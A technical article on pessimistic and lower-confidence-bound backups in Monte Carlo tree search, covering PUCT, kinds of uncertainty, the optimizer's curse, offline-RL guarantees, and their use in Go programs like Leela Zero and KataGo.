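# Pessimistic and lower-confidence-bound backups in Monte Carlo tree search

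## How tree search values a move, and three ways to be unsure of the value

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning method that grows a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time, and chooses a move by comparing the results. It dates from 2006, when Coulom combined tree search with random sampling in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) combined MCTS with neural networks. The resulting program, AlphaGo, was the first to beat a professional human player at full-sized Go.

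Each simulation ends with an evaluator, such as a neural network or a random playout to the end of the game, scoring a position at the edge of the tree. The backup is the rule that carries this score up to the moves above it. Under the standard rule, the mean backup, a move's value is the average of all the scores that have come back through it. Pessimistic backups carry up a lower value, such as the average minus a margin for uncertainty. They are appealing because a plain average gives an unreliable score the same weight as a reliable one. But whether the lower value helps depends on what the margin measures, and "uncertainty" can mean several different things in tree search.

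### The search loop

A simulation has four steps. Selection starts from the current position (the root) and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches the edge. Expansion adds a new position there, called a leaf. Evaluation scores the leaf. Backup updates every move on the path with that score. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and the tree grows deeper under the moves that look promising.

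Selection has to balance two aims: looking again at moves that have scored well and trying moves that have had little attention. Most programs descended from AlphaGo do this with a formula called PUCT. At position s, the program follows the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average score of the simulations that have gone through move a.
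- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that a policy network gave the move before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of visits, meaning simulations that have taken the move.
- N(s) is the total number of visits to all the moves available at s.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, set it to 1.1 for KataGo, a strong open-source Go program.

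The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits increase. It makes selection optimistic because it raises the scores of moves that the search has rarely tried. The bonus depends only on the prior and the visit counts, so two moves with the same prior and the same number of visits get the same bonus, even if the evaluator was trained on thousands of positions like the one that the first move leads to and none like the one that the second leads to.

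The mean backup needs two stored numbers per move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, write them as N, the visit count, and W, the sum of the scores. When a leaf gets the score v, the program adds 1 to N and v to W for every move on the path, and sets

Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a)

In a two-player game, the search also has to flip the score at alternate levels, since a good position for one side is bad for the other. When the simulations run out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. This method has barely changed since. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) describes PUCT, which includes the mean value, as the most common selection policy.

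### A small tree by hand

A one-player puzzle shows the arithmetic without the flipping. At the root the player can go Left (prior 0.6) or Right (prior 0.4). Either move leads to two follow-ups, each with a prior of 0.5. Scores are probabilities of solving the puzzle, c is 1, and ties go to the first move listed. A move with no visits has no average yet, so it starts at 0.50. According to the *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from the developers of the open-source chess engine Lc0, AlphaZero (the version of the program that also plays chess) likewise starts such moves at the value of a draw.

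| Simulation | PUCT for Left | PUCT for Right | Position scored | Score | Q of Left afterwards | Q of Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Left | 0.70 | 0.70 | none yet |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Left, first follow-up | 0.40 | 0.55 | none yet |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.07 | Right | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Right, first follow-up | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Left, second follow-up | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

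In the fifth simulation, Right has the better average, 0.60 against 0.55, but the program goes Left because Left's bonus is larger. Both moves have two visits, but Left has the higher prior, so its bonus is 0.6 × √4 / 3 = 0.40, against 0.4 × √4 / 3 = 0.27 for Right. After Left, the first follow-up has a PUCT value of 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the untried second one has 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so the program tries the second. The evaluator returns 0.85, which raises Left's average to (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.65. If the search stops here, the program plays Left because it has three visits and Right has two.

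Left was behind until a single score of 0.85 put it in front. That score may be an excellent estimate or a serious evaluation error, and the stored numbers would be the same either way.

Backing up the mean is also a design choice. A backup that took the best follow-up, as exact game-solving methods do, would put Left at 0.85 and depend even more on that one score. Coulom's original operator started as an average and moved towards the best-reply value as the number of simulations grew. The plain mean also approaches the value of the best line given enough simulations, because selection sends more and more visits to the better follow-ups and their scores come to dominate the average. Before that point, it is a blend of good and bad continuations, weighted by how often the search visited them.

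### From random playouts to learned guesses

Early programs evaluated a leaf crudely, by playing random or nearly random moves from it until the game ended and checking who had won. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, count this among the method's major benefits, because the program only has to score finished games, and the rules determine those scores. This suited Go especially well, because nobody had a reliable formula for judging an unfinished position. A single playout gives a very noisy score, and weak play can bias even a large number of them, but each one ends in a result that the rules allow.

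AlphaGo added a value network, a neural network that takes a board position and predicts the result as a single number. On positions from human expert games, Silver and colleagues found it consistently more accurate than fast playouts. One pass through it was nearly as accurate as playouts with their much stronger policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo averaged the network's score with that of a fast playout, and this mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. AlphaGo Zero dropped playouts and used its network to evaluate every unfinished position in the search.

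Value networks made tree search much stronger, but the scores in the tree were now learned estimates. A value network returns a number for any board, including boards unlike those in its training data, and the number looks the same in both cases. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that MCTS was designed for search with the true rules and no value network, so the algorithm doesn't account for uncertainty in learned values. They add that where the learned model is inaccurate, the search may choose arbitrarily bad actions.

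AlphaGo's first value network had a mild form of this problem. It was trained on complete human games and largely memorized their results, so its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Training on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play (the program playing against itself), made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. This is good evidence that the network generalizes to new positions of the sort self-play produces, but much weaker evidence that it generalizes to positions self-play seldom or never reaches.

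### Search uncertainty, outcome risk and evaluator uncertainty

Search uncertainty is the doubt that remains because a move has had few simulations, and more search reduces it. If the evaluator is a random playout and a move has won three playouts out of four, its average is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.22. After 300 wins in 400, the average is the same but the standard error is about 0.02. The bonus in PUCT derives from bandit formulas based on this kind of interval, which narrows as visits accumulate. With a value network, scoring the same position again adds little, but further visits add new positions deeper in the tree, as when Left went from 0.55 to 0.65 on its third visit.

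Outcome risk, or aleatoric uncertainty, is real chance in the environment. If a backgammon player will lose only if her opponent rolls a double six, she wins with probability 35/36, and no amount of search or study can predict the roll. Some pessimistic backups are designed to account for this risk by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

In the notation of Silver and colleagues, the next position in a game can depend on the current position, the move and a random input. Go has no random input, so every position has a fixed result under perfect play and there is no outcome risk in the strict sense. When a Go program reports a 62% chance of winning, it is forecasting how games between imperfect players would turn out from that position. Random playouts from the same position end differently only because the moves are chosen randomly. A backup that penalizes a wide spread of results in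 Go is therefore responding to something other than chance in the rules.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), cautions that chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) are not absolute categories, since a change of context can turn one into the other. For example, an opponent's habits count as chance for a program that models her as a random player, but as missing knowledge for a program that could study her past games.

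Evaluator uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, arises when a position is unlike the evaluator's training data. Oren and colleagues use a common measure of it, which is how much predictions could vary while still agreeing with the data seen so far. Perfect knowledge of the rules does not remove this uncertainty, because a Go program can generate every legal continuation correctly and still have a value network that cannot reliably score the resulting positions.

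In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that leads the Go program KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of each game, often until one move before the capture. An error like this, made with no sign of doubt, is a confident error. Search helped because deeper lines sometimes reached the capture, but even at ten million visits per move KataGo lost 72% of a 50-game sample. Extra simulations reduce search uncertainty, but they reduce the evaluator's errors only to the extent that they reach the end of the game or positions the evaluator scores correctly.

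More training may not remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it as the part of uncertainty that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition fails when the data keep coming from the same place. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, one hidden bit determines every label. However many examples a learner gathers from the first region, it remains exactly one bit short of knowing the label in the second, whereas a single example from the second region removes that uncertainty. If a small share η of the training data comes from the second region, the uncertainty shrinks, but the learner needs on the order of 1/η examples before it shrinks much.

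Go is easier than this construction because positions share structure and a network can generalize from one to another. Still, the construction fits the ring-shaped groups rather well. Years of ordinary self-play had not removed the weakness. In December 2022, KataGo's training run began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of that kind, and this change in the source of the data gradually stopped the original attack from working. Wang and colleagues then retrained their attacker, and it won again with a variation on the same trick.

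### Three moves

Suppose a program is playing a game without dice and has searched three moves thoroughly, so little search uncertainty remains. For each move, it has an estimated probability of winning and a measure of the evaluator's uncertainty on the same scale. It does not have access to the move's true value, which is the share of games the player would actually win after making it. The numbers in this example are invented.

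| Move | Estimate | Uncertainty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The mean backup uses only the column of estimates. It prefers B to A, and C to both.

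## What a lower confidence bound guarantees, and on what condition

Choosing the move with the highest estimate favors moves whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten moves are equally good and the evaluator scores each with a random error that is equally likely to raise or lower the score. The move with the top score will almost certainly have an error in its favor. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. One remedy is to lower each estimate by a margin for its uncertainty. A short proof then gives a limit on how much the program can lose, but it holds only if the margins are wide enough.

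### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the top estimate is 0.85 standard deviations too high among three options and 1.54 among ten. The formula in the notes gives about 2.5 for 100. So if every move has a true win rate of 0.5 and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the top estimate will average about 0.58 among ten moves and 0.63 among 100.

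The curse doesn't depend on the errors being normally distributed. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is correct on average. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. So on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

Equal true values are the worst case, because then only noise separates the options. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that, for three options with true values spaced one standard deviation apart, the top estimate is still 0.54 standard deviations too high on average and belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the top estimate belongs to the best option 92% of the time. The original paper put the two overestimates at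 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in its simulation, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly with spacing than that paper suggested.

The highest estimate is less likely to be too high when the estimates share errors. For example, two options might be equally good, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50% and the top estimate is right on average. Neighboring positions in a Go search differ by only a few stones, so a value network probably makes similar errors on many of them. Figures that assume independent errors therefore probably overstate the problem in Go.

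A margin matters when some estimates are much noisier than others. If all are equally noisy, it subtracts the same amount from each and leaves their order unchanged. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from offline reinforcement learning, where a program has to learn how to act from a fixed dataset. The best option always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other option gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.25. Most of the data concern the best option. If ten others appear once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gave 1 on its only trial. Its observed average is then 1, and a program that picks the highest average will choose it over the best option.

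The program's choice and the errors in its estimates come from the same data, so the program may pick an option only because the estimate for that option happens to be wrong. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this a spurious correlation.

### Deriving the guarantee

Let Q(a) be the estimate for action a, μ(a) its true value, and a* the truly best action. Let Γ(a) be the margin, for example k times the evaluator's stated uncertainty. Suppose that every estimate is within its margin of the truth:

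|Q(a) − μ(a)| ≤ Γ(a) for every action a

This condition is coverage. Now let p be the action with the highest lower bound, Q(p) − Γ(p). Then

μ(p) ≥ Q(p) − Γ(p) ≥ Q(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first inequality holds because p's estimate is too high by at most Γ(p). The second holds because p has the highest lower bound of all the actions, including a*. The third holds because the estimate for a* is too low by at most Γ(a*). So a program that plays p instead of a* loses at most 2Γ(a*). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, believe this inequality was already folklore, though they could not find an earlier paper that states it.

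The same reasoning gives a limit for the program that chooses g, the action with the highest plain estimate:

μ(g) ≥ Q(g) − Γ(g) ≥ Q(a*) − Γ(g) ≥ μ(a*) − Γ(a*) − Γ(g)

A program that picks the action with the highest estimate, g, can lose up to Γ(a*) + Γ(g). The pessimistic program's limit is 2Γ(a*), which depends only on the best action's margin. Including Γ(g) matters because actions with noisy estimates rank first more often than they should. Suppose the margin is 0.02 for the best action and 0.30 for twenty others. The pessimistic program loses at most 0.04, while the program that picks the highest estimate can lose 0.32. Adding more poorly known actions gives the latter more chances to choose wrongly but leaves the pessimistic limit at 0.04.

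The comparison reverses if the best action is the poorly known one. With a margin of 0.30 for a* and 0.02 for every other action, the pessimistic program can lose up to 0.60 and the other only up to 0.32.

In the earlier example, at k = 1, move A's lower bound is 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53 and move B's is 0.62 − 0.15 = 0.47, so the pessimistic program plays A. This is the right choice, since A's true win rate is 55% and B's is 45%. But the guarantee doesn't apply, because B's true value of 0.45 is slightly below its lower bound. At k = 1.2, B's margin is 0.18 and coverage holds for both moves. The pessimistic program's loss is then at most 2 × 0.024 = 0.048, and its actual loss is zero. For the program that follows the plain estimate and plays B, the limit is 0.204 and the actual loss is 0.10.

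### How wide the margins have to be

Any action could turn out to have the highest lower bound, so a single margin that is too small can spoil the choice. If each of 100 margins has a 5% chance of being too small, about five of them will be. When the margin is too small to cover an overestimate, the action is also more likely to be chosen. The proof requires protection against overestimates for every action the program might choose, but against underestimates only for the best action.

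When the estimates are averages of independent payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies margins that hold together. Rashidinejad and colleagues use

Γ(a) = √( log(2m/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here m is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of times action a appears in the data, and δ is the chance that at least one margin is too small. With δ at 5% and 100 trials of an action, the margin is 0.14 if it is the only action, 0.17 if there are ten and 0.20 if there are 100. Guarding against failures across many actions therefore widens the margin only slightly. Having few trials widens it much more. With ten actions, the margin for an action with one trial is 1.73, which is wider than the whole range of payoffs. The lucky option in the example above, with its average of 1, therefore gets a lower bound of −0.73 and is ruled out.

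Very wide margins make coverage easy to achieve, but they also make the guarantee too weak to be useful, because the permitted loss is proportional to Γ(a*). A Hoeffding margin allows for the largest spread the payoffs could have. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes margins that use the estimated variance instead. These are narrower for actions whose outcomes vary little, so they reject fewer actions unnecessarily.

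All these formulas rely on each payoff being an unbiased sample of the true value. A value network's scores don't meet that requirement, since the network may be wrong in the same direction throughout a branch. A margin based on visit counts covers only search uncertainty, but the margin also has to cover the evaluator's error, and the evaluator's stated uncertainty may be far too small for that. Move C has an error of 0.60 and a stated uncertainty of 0.02, so covering the error would take k = 30. At k = 1, the move's lower bound is 0.68 and the pessimistic program plays it.

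### Several decisions in a row

Jin and colleagues extend the guarantee to problems with H successive decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last decision. At each step, it estimates every action's immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, subtracts a margin and keeps the result within the possible range. It then picks the action with the highest resulting value and passes that value back to the previous step. This is a pessimistic backup, but it updates all situations at once instead of following the branches of a growing tree.

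In a sequence, coverage concerns errors in looking one step ahead. Let V be the lowered value already computed for the next step. Let BV(s, a) be the exact expected reward of action a in situation s plus the expected V afterwards, and let B̂V(s, a) be the estimate of the same quantity from the data. A set of margins is what Jin and colleagues call a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

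|B̂V(s, a) − BV(s, a)| ≤ Γ(s, a) for all situations s and actions a, at every step

Their theorem says that whenever these inequalities hold, the program's total loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

2 × the expected sum of Γ along the path that the best policy would take

The proof uses the exact one-step value minus the lowered estimate, a gap that coverage keeps between 0 and 2Γ. The program's loss is at most the expected sum of this gap along the best policy's path, minus the same sum along the program's own path. The second sum can't be negative, so the loss is at most the first sum, which is at most 2Γ for each step of the best path. Poorly known actions off that path don't affect this bound.

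But the margins add up along a path. If a win is worth 1 and each of 25 steps on the best path has a margin of 0.02, the limit is 2 × 25 × 0.02 = 1, the full value of a win, so it rules nothing out. This is less of a problem in board games, because a program that knows the rules can compute the result of each move exactly, and errors come only from the evaluator at the leaves. In a one-player game, if the program examines every line to a fixed depth and backs up the value of the best follow-up, each leaf counts as one option in the earlier derivation. The limit is then twice the margin of the leaf on the best line, however deep the tree.

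The sequential theorem has four premises.

- Coverage holds for every situation and action at once. This premise carries the argument, because it is the only link in the proof between the lowered estimates and the true values.
- The program always takes the action with the highest lowered value and passes that value back. The mean backup passes back an average instead, so the theorem doesn't apply to standard MCTS.
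- One decision-maker chooses all the actions. An opponent with opposite aims is outside the theorem.
- The data come from the same environment in which the program will act.

Jin and colleagues prove coverage for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and for an extension to kernel methods, which allow more flexible functions. Neither result applies to a deep value network, which learns its own features, so its margins must be justified separately. Papers on offline learning also use "coverage" to mean how well a dataset represents the actions that matter. A dataset may represent the best action poorly even when that action's margin is wide enough to contain the true value.

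### Good moves that are unfamiliar

The main objection to pessimism is that it also rejects good options when there is little evidence for them. Take a fourth move, D, with an estimate of 0.60, an uncertainty of 0.15 and a true value of 0.72. At k = 1, its margin covers the error, but its lower bound is only 0.45. A program choosing between A and D by lower bounds plays A and gives up 0.17, whereas one using the plain estimates would have played D.

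Xiao and colleagues show that if a dataset has many trials of the bad options and almost none of the good ones, picking the option with the highest lower bound selects a bad one, while picking the option with the highest upper bound selects a good one. They also compare worst-case performance over all problems that share the same trial count for each option. Rules that add a suitable margin to the estimated values, subtract it or ignore it all come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result, so pessimism has no advantage by this standard.

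In partial reply, giving up 0.17 is consistent with the guarantee, because D's margin permits a loss of up to 0.30. A large loss is possible only when the evidence about the best option is poor, and in that case other rules may fail too. Jin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its expected loss is at least a constant times the summed uncertainty along the best path. Their own method's loss is within a factor of this bound, and the factor depends mainly on the number of features and steps, so they describe its result as the "best effort" that the data allow.

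This reply depends on how one scores the algorithms. Xiao and colleagues show that pessimism is close to optimal if each problem's loss is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, and that the other two rules can do arbitrarily worse on this measure. But the measure is lenient on problems where the best option is hard to assess, and those are the problems where pessimism does badly. Someone who cares most about finding overlooked good moves has little reason to accept this measure.

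A more practical argument for pessimism is that it needs good data on fewer options. A pessimistic program does well if it has plenty of evidence about one good option. An optimistic program needs plenty of evidence about every option worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. Suppose there are ten options and the data are abundant for a random five. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, the limit on loss is smaller for pessimism than for optimism in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. This compares limits, not actual losses, but in their simulations the share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules grew with the number of options. Go positions often have more than 200 legal moves, which should help pessimism, although a network's blind spots are not randomly distributed.

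The limit also holds against any other option, not just the best one. If a decent move a has a small margin, the program's choice will be worse than a by at most 2Γ(a). Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a similar result for any option that the data represent well. For a program meant mainly to avoid blunders, this may be more useful than a guarantee against the best option alone.

The case for lower bounds is weaker if the aim is a low average loss. Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule and choose the highest result. This removes the optimizer's curse without a further penalty, but as Ben-Haim points out, it requires a source for the necessary probabilities. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues that relying on lower confidence bounds is inherently flawed when the aim is to minimize average loss under a prior.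 If D's 0.60 and A's 0.55 both already include the Bayesian correction, playing D is better on average despite its wider uncertainty.

Whether the program can learn from its choices also matters. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) study a learner that starts with a fixed dataset and gathers new results as it acts. Lower bounds suit a short period of use, because there is little time to benefit from exploring. Upper bounds do better over a longer period, because trying an uncertain option reveals its worth. Their algorithm therefore moves from lower to upper bounds over time. In *Reflect-then-Plan*, Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that conservative training can make a program too restrictive and unable to cope with new situations. Their method updates its estimate of the environment as it acts, and plans over the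 range of environments that remain plausible.

The learner in Sentenac and colleagues' setting receives real payoffs when it explores, whereas a tree-search simulation that stops at an unfinished position gets only another score from the evaluator. This difference may weaken the case for optimism during the search and pessimism when choosing the move, an approach that seems to suit tree search because it runs many simulations but plays only one move.

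## Where the penalty enters: the leaf, the backup, the selection rule or the final move

A tree-search program can subtract a margin for uncertainty in four places. It can lower the evaluator's score at the leaf, the value backed up from a position to its parent, the score used to choose which move to search next, or the score used to choose which move to play. The same margin can produce different results depending on where it is subtracted, because lowering a value during the search also changes which positions the program examines later.

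### What each place changes

| Place | What the program lowers | Effect on where the search goes | Effect on the stored averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Each new score, before it travels up | Changes selection at every position above | Lowers them directly |
| Backup | The value a position passes to the one above | Changes selection at every position above | Lowers them directly, sometimes again at each level |
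| Selection rule | The number used to pick the next move to search | Changes it directly | Changes them only by shifting visits between moves |
| Final move | The number used to pick the move to play | None | None |

In the five-simulation puzzle from earlier, Left's scores were 0.70, 0.40 and 0.85, and Right's were 0.58 and 0.62. Suppose a leaf penalty subtracts the evaluator's full uncertainty from each score, and that uncertainty is 0.30 for the 0.85 and 0.02 for each of the others. Left's average drops from 0.65 to 0.54 and Right's from 0.60 to 0.58, so the sixth simulation goes to Right instead of Left. But if the program stops after five simulations and plays the most visited move, it still plays Left, which has three visits to Right's two. When visit counts decide the move, a leaf penalty can change the choice only by redirecting later simulations.

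To apply a penalty at the backup, a program has to recompute each position's value from the moves below it, subtract a margin and pass the result up, whereas the mean backup carries each leaf score to the root unchanged. If the program subtracts a margin of 0.02 at every level, a line ten moves deep loses 0.20, while a leaf penalty of 0.02 takes off only 0.02.

A penalty on the final move is the least intrusive, since it leaves the search itself unchanged. It is also the most limited, because by the time the program applies it, an unreliable score deep in the tree has already gone into the averages, and the program can only compare the totals at the root.

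### Optimistic search, pessimistic choice

PUCT raises the value of moves that have had few visits, while a lower confidence bound reduces it. A program can use both because searching a move has different consequences from playing it. For two moves whose scores both have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin subtracted from each mean score is 1.96 × 0.2 / √n, where n is the move's number of visits. This margin would give a 95% interval if the scores were independent samples.

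| Move | Visits | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.528 | 0.552 |
| F | 20 | 0.60 | 0.512 | 0.688 |
| F after more search | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.591 | 0.609 |

With 20 visits, F has a higher upper bound than E but a lower lower bound, so F is the better move to search while E is the better move to play. If F turns out to be bad, searching it wastes a few simulations out of a thousand, but playing it could lose the game. Searching F also narrows its interval. If its average is still 0.60 after 2,000 visits, both of its bounds are higher than E's, and F becomes the better move to play as well.

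Under the mean backup, exploring poor moves lowers the averages above them, because every score that comes back counts towards those averages. KataGo's release notes, *Releases*, describe this happening when too many search threads ran at once. Some threads had to examine poor moves because others had already taken the good ones, and the poor scores lowered the averages enough for KataGo to miss tactics or play very strange moves.

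One solution is to use separate rules for exploring moves and computing values. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) uses a selection rule that gives extra visits to moves with a lot of unexplored tree below them. If such a move turns out badly, the extra visits would make the position above it look worse than it is. The program therefore keeps a second set of visit counts, which increase as if the ordinary selection rule had chosen the moves, and uses them to weight the average it backs up.

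### How a penalty can starve a move

A selection rule that always followed the move with the highest lower bound would choose E, at 0.528 against F's 0.512. Each further visit would narrow E's margin, so its bound would rise towards 0.54 as long as its average held. F's bound would stay at 0.512, because only visits to F can narrow F's margin. Ten more visits to F with the same average would put it ahead, but the search would return to F only if E's results got worse.

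PUCT avoids this trap because the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing. In *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a thread on a Go forum, xela goes through the log of a search by the open-source Go program Leela Zero. All the early simulations went to P18, which had a network prior of 45%. Meanwhile the bonus for P2, which had a prior of 29%, rose until P2 overtook P18 at the 14th simulation. The bonus has no upper limit, so with enough simulations the program tries every move.

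Adding a fixed penalty to PUCT delays the point at which the exploration bonus brings the search back to a move. With c at 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.05 and nine visits has a bonus of 1.1 × 0.05 × √N / 10, where N is the total number of visits at the position. If the move's average stays 0.05 below the leading move's PUCT value, it gets its tenth visit when N reaches about 83. A penalty of 0.15 widens the gap to 0.20, which delays the tenth visit until N is about 1,320. Because the bonus grows with the square root of N, a gap four times as wide takes sixteen times as many visits to close. A program that runs 800 simulations per move would stop before then.

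Penalties at the leaf and in the backup can also leave some moves with too few simulations, because selection uses the lowered averages. A program can prevent this by storing two values for each move, a plain average to guide the search and a lowered one for the final choice. The drawback is that it uses simulations on moves that the penalty may rule out in the final choice.

Whether starvation does harm depends on what further visits would have revealed. If the evaluator's estimates are equally uncertain everywhere below F, another thousand visits may add little information, and skipping them saves time. If F soon leads to finished games or to positions with more certain estimates, a few more visits could resolve the uncertainty about F. Distinguishing these cases often requires searching F.

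### Lower confidence bounds at the root

Leela Zero began using lower confidence bounds to choose its final move in version 0.17, released on April 4, 2019. The release notes list this as an improvement, without a formula, a reason or a measured gain in strength. But the log that xela posted includes the bounds themselves, and they are enough to recover the formula. A move with one visit has a placeholder of −999,999. After two visits, P18's bound is −4,061, and after three visits the bound for the starting position is −18.6. To within 0.2%, the last two figures match the textbook formula

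LCB = mean − t · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of visits, and t is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution for a one-sided error rate of one in 100,000. This distribution accounts for how poorly a few scores estimate their own spread. The multiplier is 31,831 for two visits, 224 for three, about 5.6 for 20 and about 4.3 for 1,000. The bounds are therefore meaningless after only a handful of visits, as xela notes, and later settle just below the average.

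With these multipliers, E's bound is 0.513 and F's is about 0.35. If F's average stays at 0.60, F overtakes E after about 105 visits, compared with 30 under the fixed multiplier of 1.96.

The notes don't name the rule that Leela Zero used before. The usual rule, according to Moerland and colleagues, is to play the move with the most visits. That rule is even more cautious than a lower confidence bound, because F would need more than 1,000 visits to replace E, however good its results were. A lower confidence bound is pessimistic compared with picking the highest average, but it lets the program switch to a good move found late in the search sooner than the most-visits rule would.

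The bound also helps when the search finds a flaw in the most-visited move. Suppose E's average falls to 0.50 after 1,000 visits, while another move has averaged 0.54 over 300 visits with the same spread. E still has the most visits, but the other move has the higher bound, 0.490 against 0.473. Given enough time, the other move would also become the most visited, because PUCT sends more simulations to the move with the better average. The two rules differ mainly when the program has to move before that happens.

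This may be why the change made programs stronger. KataGo's *Releases* from June 2019 introduce an implementation of Leela Zero's method for match games and report "a noticeable boost in match strength", but give no figure. According to later notes, version 1.8 fixed a bug that had stopped the bound from acting on the move with the highest prior. The fix added perhaps 10 Elo, and a 10-point lead means an expected score of about 51%. Version 1.12 made the method smoother and extended it to moves with fewer visits, for a mild gain in short searches. The evidence points to a real improvement, but the size of the whole effect is unclear.

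### Many visits to a wrong value

The margin in this formula measures search uncertainty, so it shrinks towards zero as visits accumulate. When F goes from 20 visits to 2,000 with the same average, its bound rises from about 0.35 to about 0.58, whether its true value is 0.60 or 0.10. A penalty based on the evaluator's uncertainty doesn't have to shrink with more visits.

The margin also doesn't reflect errors that a value network repeats throughout a branch. If the network gives similar high scores to all the positions below a losing move, the spread s is small and the bound is close to an average that is too high.

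*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo's choices with perfect play on Go endgame puzzles that a solver can solve exactly. In the 22 original problems, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The paper also uses modified versions from Müller's earlier work, in which the contested areas are clearly separated so that the solver can handle them.

In one modified problem, four moves win. KataGo began choosing one of them, P9, after 1,600 visits, but P9's value fell as the search went deeper and the program switched to C5, which loses. The lower confidence bounds of the losing moves stayed high throughout, well above their true value of zero. In one of the original problems, K1 is the only winning move, yet its estimated win rate never reached 0.4. After 25,600 visits, almost every new visit went to F11, a losing move.

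Husna and Müller picked these two cases because the mistakes were interesting, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur. KataGo did much better on easier endgames. Starting from positions along the solver's winning lines, it kept the win in 90.8% of matches against the solver, with 500 visits per move. But the problem extended beyond the two cases. As Husna and Müller raised the visit limit from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell.

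### Uncertainty as a reason to search more

Several methods treat uncertainty during the search as a reason to revisit a move rather than as a reason to penalize it. Moerland and colleagues estimate how much of the tree below a position is unexplored, using a number between 0 and 1. A new leaf gets 0 if the game ends there and 1 otherwise. Each position above takes the average of its moves' values, weighted by visits, with an untried move counting as one visit with a value of 1. For example, if one move has two visits and a value of 1/2, and the only other move has one visit and ends the game, the position's value is (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 1/3. The program multiplies each move's exploration bonus by this number, so a fully explored branch gets no bonus.

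One test of the idea used a puzzle called the Chain. At every step, one action ends the game with nothing and the other moves one step along the chain, with a reward of 1 only at the far end. A chain of length N has just N + 1 possible endings, so a program could check them all quickly. Standard MCTS takes exponentially long because it keeps returning to dead ends it has already seen. It made some progress on a chain of length 10 but none on chains of 25, 50 or 100. The modified search learned on all of them. On four more typical tasks, including two Atari games, the modified methods matched or beat standard MCTS, with the clearest gains when there were few simulations.

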